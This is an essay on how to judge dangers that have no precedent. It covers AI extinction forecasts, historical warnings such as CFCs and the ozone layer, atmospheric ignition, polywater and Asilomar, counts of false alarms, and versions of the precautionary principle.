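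The wording of the question also affects the answer. When the institute asked 912 college graduates for a percentage, their median estimate for extinction from AI was 2%. It later gave respondents from the same sample some examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". Their median estimate was then 1 in 30 million. Most of them had presumably never thought of a probability before they were asked, and titotal attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers one already has in mind.

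More careful methods don't always help. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard. In one case, two teams used the same simple model to estimate the chance that experiments on influenza would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would spread, but one team's answer was more than ten million times the other's. Beard and his co-authors still think that people who have to set priorities need numbers, and they recommend structured ways of questioning experts.

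The Forecasting Research Institute ran another survey in May and June 2026, which asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, a much lower threshold than extinction. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the probability by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. According to the institute, the 2022 medians for a catastrophe of this size were 12% for experts and 2.13% for superforecasters. The comparison shows little about whether experts have become more or less worried, because the panels were different and the 2026 question specified how fast AI would progress.

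### Why a good track record doesn't settle it

We normally decide which forecasters to trust by checking their past forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this fails for rare events, because the usual scoring methods barely penalize overestimates. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. Under one standard scoring method, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before their scores would reliably show that the first was better. Under another, it would take about a trillion. Underestimates can be penalized far more heavily. Under one of these methods, a forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. A forecaster who is unsure therefore has a reason to choose the high end of their range.

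They go too far in concluding that systematic overestimation of rare events is "simply empirically undetectable". Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, and the real chance of each is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if the forecaster were right, the chance of that would be only 5%, by the rule of three. An overall score would hide the problem, but checking the 1% forecasts alone would reveal it. That check couldn't show whether someone who overestimates plane crashes also overestimates extinction.

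The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply biased against new technology.

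Before these results, Narayanan and Kapoor said that if we trust any of the extinction estimates, it should be the superforecasters'. The results weaken that advice, but they don't show that we should trust the experts instead. People's short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with how worried they were about the long run. Being wrong about a mathematics competition also doesn't imply being wrong about extinction, since a person could expect rapid progress and still think that we will keep control.

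### If the estimates are unreliable, is anyone entitled to feel safe?

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. One reader of the essay asked how they could be so confident about what would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it.

This is a good objection to that particular claim, which is a prediction about the same unprecedented danger and needs the same kind of support as the forecasts they reject. The objection is weaker against their main position, because they don't say that the risk is low. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader accepted this but added that the policies should also do some good if the risk is high, which seems fair.

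In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they looked mainly for reasons the estimates might be too high. They think that people who use high estimates to justify restricting others' freedom have to defend those numbers against the suspicion of exaggeration. This may be a reasonable principle for deciding when a government can restrict something, but it doesn't make the danger less likely. Somebody who only wants to know the probability has to look for mistakes in both directions.

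Another reader pointed out that it isn't clear what forecasters assume about our own behaviour when they give these numbers. If we were certain to deflect any large asteroid, the chance that one would destroy us would be about zero, but it would be a mistake to conclude that we needn't deflect it. A low estimate for AI might mean that the forecaster thinks the technology is harmless, or expects people to take the danger seriously and deal with it in time. An estimate of the second kind isn't a reason to do nothing, since it depends on people acting.

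Suppose, finally, that a person has heard three estimates of some danger, 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and has no idea which is right. If they give each the same weight, the average is about 1 in 300, and nearly all of it comes from the highest estimate. So a person who is uncertain between these numbers can't act as though the lowest were correct. But equal weights may just be Ed's mistake in another form. If the person has good reason to give the 1 in 100 estimate a weight of only 1%, and splits the rest evenly between the other two, the average falls to about 1 in 6,700. To choose between these averages, they would have to examine the reasons behind the 1 in 100 estimate, because the disagreement alone doesn't show how much weight it deserves.

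## How have earlier warnings without precedent turned out?

Scientists have several times warned of harms that nobody had yet seen. Some of these dangers were real, some didn't exist, and some remain undecided. The warnings are too few, and people remember them too selectively, to give a reliable base rate. But the individual cases show which kinds of evidence were worth trusting before there was an example.

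### Spray cans and the ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Manufacturers put CFCs in spray cans and refrigerators because they weren't poisonous and hardly reacted with anything. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere removes them. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which attack ozone in two steps:

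Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Nobody had measured any loss of ozone from CFCs, but Molina and Rowland had separate evidence for the parts of the danger. Chemists had studied the reactions in laboratories, and the British scientist James Lovelock had found CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, in roughly the amounts expected if most of the CFCs ever made were still in the atmosphere. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, called the theory unproven and promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health.

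Some governments acted without waiting for that evidence. Oregon passed a ban on CFC spray cans in 1975, and the United States and a few other countries restricted them nationally over the next few years. Most other uses of CFCs continued. As chemists revised the reaction rates, the eventual ozone loss forecast by panels of the US National Academy of Sciences rose from about 7% in 1976 to more than 16% in 1979, then fell to between 2% and 4% in 1984, which made the warning look weaker.

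In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third or more since the early 1970s. The theory had predicted a small, gradual loss all over the world, greatest about 40 kilometres up, but the hole opened over one continent, in one season, and much lower down. The models had included only reactions between gases. In the Antarctic winter, ice clouds form in the stratosphere, and reactions on the ice particles convert chlorine from harmless compounds into forms that destroy ozone when the sun returns.

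Research flights in August and September 1987 found the least ozone where there was the most chlorine monoxide, which was strong evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone. That September, before the scientists announced those results, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting CFCs. The treaty's scientific panel estimated in 2022 that Antarctic ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066.

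As doubters said, the theory was incomplete in 1974, and it was still incomplete in 1984. But the chemistry it left out made the damage worse than forecast. People who were reassured when forecasts of ozone loss fell had assumed that any remaining errors would be small or would overstate the danger. The damage was demonstrated eleven years after the 1974 warning, too late to avoid the ozone hole, because the main CFCs stay in the air for roughly 50 to 100 years.

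### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

The physicists who designed the first atomic bomb had to consider a danger that could not be allowed to happen even once. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse, releasing energy that would heat more air until the whole atmosphere burned. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, report that Hans Bethe estimated the probability was very low and that Robert Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to discuss the danger with the physicist Arthur Compton. Oppenheimer and Compton concluded that they would need experiments to be sure, since nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

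The bomb test went ahead in July 1945 without those experiments. Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, wrote a detailed argument the following year in a secret report, LA-602.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" compared the rate at which fusion would produce energy in very hot air with the rate at which the air would lose it. Air this hot loses energy mainly because fast electrons give off X-rays when they swerve past nuclei, and the X-rays escape. If the loss is greater than the gain at every temperature, the fusion dies out. Where a number was unknown, the paper used one that exaggerated the danger. For example, it assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they collide hard enough, and that every fusion releases 17.7 million electronvolts, the yield of one of the most energetic reactions.

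Even so, the loss was always greater than the gain. The safety factor, defined as the loss divided by the gain, fell as the temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees.

Life on Earth had a wider margin of safety than the factor of 1.6, because the air could not get anywhere near that temperature. A bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius, because fast particles would carry the energy out of anything smaller. According to the report's abstract, which Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints in part, this would take a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. In such a large hot region, the electrons would also lose energy to light, which would widen the margin further. Wiescher and Langanke put the temperature of the air in real explosions at a few million degrees, more than ten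 thousand times too cool.

The three physicists still asked for further work, because the argument was complicated and nobody had tested its foundations by experiment. Physicists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, ran the experiments in the 1950s, while the United States was developing much larger hydrogen bombs. They collided nitrogen nuclei and found that the nuclei fused less readily than Teller's group had assumed. Other physicists later calculated that the fire would go out even if nitrogen were many times as reactive as the best fusion fuel known.

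This was a good way to deal with a danger that nobody could safely demonstrate. The physicists worked out what would have to be true for the disaster to happen, took the worst plausible value for each unknown, and then measured the most doubtful one. The order is harder to defend, because they tested the bomb before anyone had done the measurements. At the time of the test they were relying on Bethe's estimate, which was correct.

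### The bomb that was twice too big

Ord and colleagues gave Castle Bravo, the American hydrogen bomb test of 1 March 1954, as their example of a sound theory applied through a model that left out a reaction. The bomb was about twice as powerful as its designers had calculated. Its fuel contained two kinds of lithium, and the designers knew that neutrons would turn the lighter kind, lithium-6, into tritium, which fuses easily. They supposedly overlooked that fast neutrons also make tritium from lithium-7.

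The explanation is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, agree that physicists in 1954 knew little about lithium-7. On the day of the test, a journal published an early measurement of part of the tritium-producing reaction, with an estimate about seven times too low. By July the known size of the reaction had grown more than sixfold, so it was natural to blame lithium-7. But scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, simulated the test with modern computer codes and found that lithium-7 had contributed little to the yield. A colleague at the rival Livermore laboratory got similar results with Livermore's codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers misjudged how materials behave under extreme pressure, and they say the real reason may never be fully understood.

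This makes Bravo a better example of Ord and colleagues' point. Some of the world's best weapons physicists were wrong by a factor of two, and many experts also believed the wrong explanation of the mistake for decades.

Teller's factor of 1.6 was the margin at about 100 billion degrees, and doubling a bomb's yield doesn't bring the air anywhere near that temperature. Bravo's error of a factor of two therefore doesn't show that Teller's margin was too small. The two calculations also had different aims. Bravo's designers were trying to predict the actual yield, so they could err in either direction. Teller's group was looking for a limit and chose pessimistic values for the doubtful numbers, so most errors would have overstated the danger. A worst-case calculation can still fail if there is a mechanism nobody has thought of, and LA-602 acknowledged a remote possibility that the air could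 burn in some less simple way.

### Water that didn't exist

In the 1960s, Soviet chemists reported that water that condensed inside very thin quartz tubes turned into a syrupy liquid with a higher boiling point and a lower freezing point than normal. Western laboratories made it too, and people named it polywater. In 1969 *Nature* printed a letter from the scientist F. J. Donahoe warning that polywater might grow "at the expense of normal water" and, if any escaped, might convert all the water on Earth and kill everything.

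Within a few years, chemists had shown that the samples were ordinary water full of impurities. One of them, Denis Rousseau, found that his own sweat gave a very similar spectrum. Hansson argues that if scientists had heeded the warning, nobody would have tried to repeat the polywater experiments, and we might still not know that polywater doesn't exist. This favours the doubters, because a precaution that forbids research can preserve a mistaken fear indefinitely.

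The lesson applies to precautions that stop all research. Scientists could have stopped making polywater and still analysed the small samples they already had, which might have exposed the impurities. They could also have looked for cases where the same process occurs naturally, as physicists later did for particle colliders. Damp air has been condensing in fine cracks in quartz rock for billions of years. If polywater formed there and spread, the oceans would already have turned into it.

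Hansson also proposes four signs that a vague danger deserves attention: the activity is new; it involves more uncertainty than not doing it; its effects have no clear limit in space or time; and it disturbs a complex system, such as the atmosphere, that may not recover its balance. CFCs had all four. Polywater seemed to have them too, until someone considered that water and quartz have long been in contact in nature. The signs therefore help in choosing which warnings to investigate, but they don't show which are true.

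### Asilomar

By the early 1970s, biologists could cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. Nobody had seen this happen, but they knew that the bacterium lived in people, that the virus caused tumours in animals, and that the new technique could combine the two.

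In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards that matched the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later.

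No epidemic followed, and genetically engineered bacteria were soon making human insulin. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted doing so and thought the fears had been groundless. Berg regarded the meeting as a success, because scientists had gained the public's trust and carried on with their work.

The safeguards might explain the clean record up to the late 1970s, so the record after the rules were loosened is better evidence. Thousands of laboratories then did similar experiments with fewer precautions, and none caused an outbreak of the kind people had feared. Researchers also tested the danger directly by giving mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and the mice didn't become infected. So Watson was largely right about how dangerous those experiments were. But he knew this partly from tests done after 1975, and a pause of about seven months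 was a small sacrifice for time to plan them.

Not every genetic engineering experiment has proved safe. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile reported that adding one gene to the mousepox virus had produced a strain that killed even many vaccinated mice. The virus doesn't infect people, but the result showed that adding a gene could make a germ much more dangerous without anyone intending it.

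### Two dangers that are still pending

In December 2024 the biologist Kate Adamala and 37 co-authors warned in *Science* about mirror-image bacteria, which nobody has made. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. Adamala and her co-authors feared it could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread unchecked.

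The evidence again supports separate parts of the warning. Chemists have made mirror proteins and found that enzymes have trouble breaking them down, and in 2022 a team in China built a large mirror enzyme that copies genetic information. A mirror bacterium might not find enough to eat, since most food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. But according to the warning, some nutrients have no handedness, and a bacterium living on light and carbon dioxide would hardly need those that do.

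The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria thought that building one would take at least a decade. They recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it to be safe, but they didn't object to making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. Several of them had hoped to create mirror cells, so they were arguing against their own research plans, which is some reason to take them seriously. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester during 2025 to discuss where the limits should be. Hansson's lesson about polywater is relevant here, but researchers can test how immune systems respond to mirror proteins or fragments of mirror cell walls without creating anything that can reproduce.

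The other pending danger is to encryption. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a large quantum computer to break the codes that protect most banking, email and government traffic. Nobody is known to have built a computer big enough. In 2001, researchers at IBM used Shor's method to factorise 15. In May 2025 the Google researcher Craig Gidney estimated that a machine with fewer than a million imperfect quantum bits could break a widely used code in under a week, down from his 2019 estimate of 20 million.

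Officials have acted before anyone has broken a real code with a quantum computer. The US standards institute, NIST, published its first three quantum-resistant standards in August 2024. In a draft plan that November, it proposed discouraging the weaker versions of today's methods after 2030 and disallowing all the vulnerable ones after 2035. The National Security Agency requires most new equipment for national security systems to support the new methods from January 2027. In guidance issued in 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre asked organisations to plan by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. In a roadmap the same year, the European Union asked member states to start by the end of 2026 and to protect high-risk systems by the end of 2030.

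They are acting early because a spy can copy encrypted messages now and read them once the computer exists. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years for which information must stay secret, *y* the number of years needed to change the encryption, and *z* the number of years until someone has a suitable quantum computer. People are already too late if

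*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 20 years and needs 5 years to change its systems, and a quantum computer that can break its current encryption is 15 years away. A spy who copies records during those 5 years can read them when the machine arrives, at least 5 years before their required secrecy ends. If the hospital waited for a demonstration before starting the change, the spy could also read every record copied in the meantime.

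In 2024 the White House estimated that the change would cost the US government about $7.1 billion by 2035, not counting national security systems. Officials accept that cost for a danger without a working example, which suggests that they don't always require a demonstration before acting. A doubter can answer that few other warnings are as well supported, because anyone can check the mathematics of Shor's method and the only open question is whether engineers can build the machine.

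### How many alarms were false?

The opposite worry is that people who act on a danger without precedent will usually waste their effort. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 European Environment Agency chapter, Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often this happens. They searched for published claims that a government had regulated a nonexistent danger, and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms. Most came from a handful of books and other works, several by critics of regulation.

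They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the risk wasn't there. The cases sort as follows:

| How they classified the case | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
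| People raised an alarm but no government acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only one of several dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one danger could have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American limits on irradiating food, and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 in case a crop disease returned in force.

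The swine flu case shows how expensive a false alarm can be. In January 1976, a flu virus resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. As far as anyone knew, a new strain had always led to a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate the entire country. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came. Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, appeared in about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. The federal government spent over $100 million on the programme and later paid $83 million in compensation.

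Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was clearly wrong given what people knew at the time. But one adviser had suggested a more limited precaution, making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, and the committee never properly discussed it. Its members may have had a good reason to reject the idea, since distributing the vaccine would have taken time. However, before the programme was over, they had early results from British volunteers and from monkeys suggesting that the virus was mild.

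Hansen and Tickner conclude from their four cases that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with real dangers that governments ignored, but the evidence is weaker than their conclusion suggests.

The definition excludes many of the cases that worry critics. No government withdrew the MMR vaccine, for instance, so the scare about it counts as an unregulated alarm, even though frightened parents in Britain stopped having their children vaccinated. The definition would also exclude polywater, because no regulator acted. And the defence of the American halt in building nuclear plants is partly that nuclear electricity was expensive, which may be a good reason not to build a plant but isn't a danger.

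It is also hard to classify a warning as "false", because that requires good evidence that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner mention that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer. If we leave out the 32 uncertain cases and compare the 4 false alarms with the 28 real dangers, 12.5% were false. The data are also consistent with a share of 56% (36 out of 64), which would be correct if all 32 uncertain cases turned out to be harmless and regulators had acted in each.

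The count may have set too low a threshold for calling a danger "real". It comes from an earlier article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). In a reply, *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that they had called dangers real when nobody had shown any actual or potential harm. He said they had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and statistical associations as known causes. By such criteria, he argued, even a danger that doesn't exist could count as real. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but remain confident that genuine false alarms are rare.

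Hansen and Tickner's sample can't establish that either. It contains only cases that somebody had complained about in print, so it leaves out false alarms that nobody criticised. The ignored dangers they compare it with come largely from the agency's collection of case studies, whose editors chose them as examples of ignored dangers. Because the two lists were compiled in different ways, they can't be used to compare the rates of false alarms and ignored dangers. The review does show that a published accusation is poor evidence of overreaction, since nearly a third of the accusations were about dangers that Hansen and Tickner judged to be real.

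It also has limited relevance to unprecedented dangers, because flu epidemics and crop diseases had happened many times before 1976. The rate of false alarms may well be different when governments act on something entirely new.

### Why famous cases mislead

People mostly discuss the warnings they remember, which aren't a fair sample. Suppose scientists issued 1,000 warnings in a century and 50 came true. If historians remember 40 of those 50 but only 40 of the 950 mistaken ones, then half of the remembered warnings came true, although only one in twenty of all the warnings did. A writer who collects embarrassing mistakes can create the opposite impression from the same 1,000. The CFC warning is famous because it proved right and the polywater warning because it was absurd, so neither is evidence of how often warnings come true.

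A successful precaution also removes the evidence that it was necessary. Ozone depletion is on Hansen and Tickner's list because a 1994 book had called it a false alarm. A 2009 simulation led by the NASA scientist Paul Newman found that, without the treaty, about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065. Yet most people have never noticed any effect of ozone loss on their own lives, and someone who knew nothing about the treaty might conclude that the warnings were unfounded.

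If a precaution has a 95% chance of preventing a real harm, then seeing no harm has a likelihood ratio of 0.95, and lowers a 10% probability of danger only to about 9.5%. Seeing no harm doesn't prove that the precaution worked either, because there would also be no harm if the danger had never existed.

To tell a prevented harm from a false alarm, people need evidence other than the lack of disaster. For CFCs, they could measure the chlorine in the stratosphere and the damage that had already begun. For recombinant DNA, they could loosen the rules and see whether harm followed. The warning about quantum computers should also be easy to check. If everyone changes their encryption in time and somebody later builds the machine, they can try it on a message that uses the old encryption. The warning about mirror bacteria is harder to check. Researchers can test the immune response to the separate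 parts, but if everyone keeps an agreement never to make a whole bacterium, nobody will ever see whether it would have spread.

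## When does a possible danger justify action before it is shown?

People who act on a warning before they have an example of the danger may waste money on one that doesn't exist, but if they wait, the example may come too late to be useful. A simple model, with numbers that are only illustrative, shows when each mistake is worse.

Suppose a government plans to put a new kind of battery in every home, and an engineer warns that the batteries may explode when they get old. The government can redesign them now, at a cost of c, or wait until somebody has seen one explode. If the engineer is wrong, waiting costs nothing. If she is right, a battery may explode in an empty garage while there is still time to replace the others, at a later cost of c′. Or no such example comes in time, batteries explode all over the country, and the loss is L. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, and q the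 chance that, if it is real, a survivable example arrives in time. The expected cost of waiting is then:

p × [q × c′ + (1 − q) × L]

Let p be 5%, and let c be 10 million, c′ 20 million and L 1,000 million.

| Chance of a survivable example in time (q) | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice, if acting now costs 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 million | Wait |
| 95% | 3.45 million | Wait |
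| 50% | 25.5 million | Act |
| 0% | 50 million | Act |

If the government installs the batteries over twenty years, the oldest would explode first, so q is high and the government should wait. If it installs them all in one summer, they will age together, so q is low and it should act now. The warning is equally likely to be true in both cases. Waiting and acting now cost the same when q is about 82%. When q is 50%, acting now is still cheaper on average, even though it wastes money 19 times out of 20.

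Doubters and worriers usually argue about p, but anyone who recommends waiting for an example also assumes something about q. If q is 95%, acting now is better only if p is above about 14%, but that threshold falls to about 2% if q is 50%.

The model leaves a lot out. It assumes that acting now removes the danger completely, and that c includes lost benefits, such as a year without the batteries. It also assumes that the example itself does no harm and that everybody believes it. If the manufacturer disputes what happened in the garage for three years, the example has not arrived in time. When the possible loss is all of humanity, people will not agree on a number for L.

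### The Collingridge dilemma

The Collingridge dilemma is a difficulty with waiting until a danger is shown. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

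In the model, it means c′ grows while people wait. After ten years, electricians, house builders and power companies may all rely on the batteries, and replacing them may cost 300 million instead of 20 million. Waiting then has an expected cost of 16.75 million even if the chance q that an example comes in time is 95%, so the government should act now.

Collingridge recommended introducing new technologies in small steps rather than banning them, keeping designs flexible and decisions decentralised, and avoiding technologies that make this impossible. The government could put batteries in a hundred homes five years before the rest, which would raise q and keep c′ low. This works only when a mistake in the trial stays small. It would not have worked for CFCs, because their effect on the ozone layer could not be confined to one town.

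### Rio and Wingspread

Many treaties and laws include a precautionary principle, a rule that permits or requires protective action before a harm is scientifically certain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares the two most quoted versions.

Governments agreed on one version of the precautionary principle at the United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments must not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to protect the environment. Another version comes from a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. It says that people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even if some causes and effects "are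 not fully established scientifically", and that whoever proposes an activity that poses such a threat should bear the burden of proof.

Under the Rio wording, the government could still decide against redesigning the batteries because of the cost, but not because nobody had proved they explode. Under the Wingspread wording, which leaves out both "serious or irreversible" and "cost-effective", the government should act. Anyone who demands that a danger be demonstrated first has to reject both versions, but many people who accept the Rio version would find the Wingspread one far too strict.

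The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has called the weaker kind of principle trivial, because everybody already agrees that action doesn't require certainty. The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that people often use uncertainty as a reason for doing nothing. For example, Edward Teller held that policy should ignore nuclear winter while its effects were uncertain. Steel also points out that the weak principle rules out some methods of deciding, such as those that can't give an answer without precise probabilities. When nobody has those probabilities, officials who insist on such a method will wait indefinitely.

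### When should people prepare for the worst case?

Neither wording explains how to choose between options when the probabilities are unknown. One proposal is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This is much too cautious as a general rule. Suppose one option yields a benefit of either 7 or 6, and another yields either 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

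In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, defended the maximin rule for cases that meet four conditions:

1. The decision-makers have no probabilities for the outcomes, or only very unreliable ones.
2. They care relatively little about anything they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options they would reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
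4. The outcomes are realistic, so only credible threats count.

Gardiner thinks buying insurance meets these conditions, and that they also explain what people disagree about in debates over precautions against climate change. The second condition excludes many new technologies because some people care a great deal about the possible gain, such as a patient whose illness a new technique might cure or anyone who expects AI to end poverty.

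Even people who want to be cautious can disagree about which option is the cautious one. Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Some scientists think the treatment would work, others think the lake will recover anyway, and others think it will die whatever anyone does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the death of the lake as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, which gives these results:

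| | Treatment works | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The worst result of treating the lake is −17 and the worst result of doing nothing is −12, so doing nothing is the maximin choice. A rival rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best one achievable in the same circumstances. The regret from treating the lake is at most 5, but the regret from doing nothing can reach 7, if the treatment would have worked, so this rule favors treatment. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst outcome, but someone who let a curable lake die might not feel they had been careful.

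*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, concludes that no single principle matches our intuitions about these cases. It proposes a handful of precautionary practices drawn from navigation and denies that anyone can rank them from weak to strong. The lake case gives some support to this, since neither rule is simply a stronger version of the other.

### Does "realistic" bring the demand back?

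Gardiner's fourth condition, that the danger be realistic, could bring back the demand for demonstration. A doubter could say that only things that have already happened are realistic, and by that standard no unprecedented danger would ever meet the condition.

Defenders of precaution require evidence that a danger is plausible. The philosopher David Resnik, for example, wants scientific arguments, which can appeal to precedent, analogy, how well the threat fits with what scientists already know, or how much it explains. The 1974 warning about CFCs met this standard because chemists had measured the separate reactions, whereas a warning about a demon army would not. Doubters are right to ask for evidence, but it doesn't have to be a working example of the danger.

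It is harder to say how much evidence is enough. Gardiner's first condition is that the probabilities are missing or unreliable, yet nobody can call a threat realistic without some idea of how likely it is. Both conditions can hold only if people can sometimes tell that a danger's probability is well above negligible without being able to say whether it is 2% or 20%. That seems possible, since a climber who sees a frayed rope can tell that it is dangerous without knowing how likely it is to break.

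A common suggestion is that the graver the harm, the less evidence people should need before they act. Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, accept that this has some appeal, but ask who decides how grave the harm is. An environmental regulator may consider the extinction of an Alaskan salmon species a disaster, while a construction company considers it minor. In 2012 a $15 million highway project in Texas stopped for several weeks because somebody found a spider on the site, one that people had believed was extinct. If one person's judgement that a harm is severe were enough to lower the standard of evidence, the standard would almost always be low. This is a serious problem in disputes about protecting a species, but less of one for existential risk, because nearly everybody agrees that human extinction would be severe.

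Carter and Peterson also describe a problem with combining two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose people know for certain that one activity has a 30% chance of wiping out the salmon, and have a weak reason to believe that another has an 80% chance. They then have to decide which to restrict first. They can use the formula that Ord and his colleagues applied to collider reports, if they are willing to put numbers on their doubts. If the weak reason has a 1 in 4 chance of being sound, and the risk is 5% if it is unsound, the second activity has a risk of about 24%, so the first is worse. If people can't supply even rough numbers, the formula can't tell them which activity is worse.

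### Could the precaution cause the catastrophe?

The philosopher Neil Manson compared Pascal's wager to one simple form of precaution, under which people should prevent any activity that could possibly lead to a catastrophe, however improbable. Pascal thought that believing in God was the safe bet, but there could be a God who rewards people for following the evidence and punishes those who believe in order to be safe. Similarly, any precaution could possibly lead to a catastrophe. A ban on the batteries could make people burn more oil, the oil could run short, and countries could go to war over it. Under a rule that counts every possibility, the government would have to both ban the batteries and not ban them.

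Sunstein makes a similar charge, but about ordinary risks. He defines strong precaution as regulating whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Regulations create risks too, so strong precaution forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, nitrites in cured meat may contribute to cancer, but they also prevent botulism, so strong precaution would forbid both using them and leaving them out.

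Defenders of precaution answer that hardly anyone supports the principle Sunstein describes. Most versions apply only to serious threats, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. This is a fair reply to the claim that precaution is always self-defeating, but people still have to compare the two dangers in each case, and sometimes, as with nitrites, the comparison is close.

Steel tries to build that comparison into the principle by requiring proportionality. On this account, a precautionary rule must specify a harm, how much people must know about it before acting, and what precaution they should take. Proportionality adds the requirements of consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the rule must not also recommend against the precaution it recommends. If several precautions meet that requirement, efficiency means that people should choose the least costly one.

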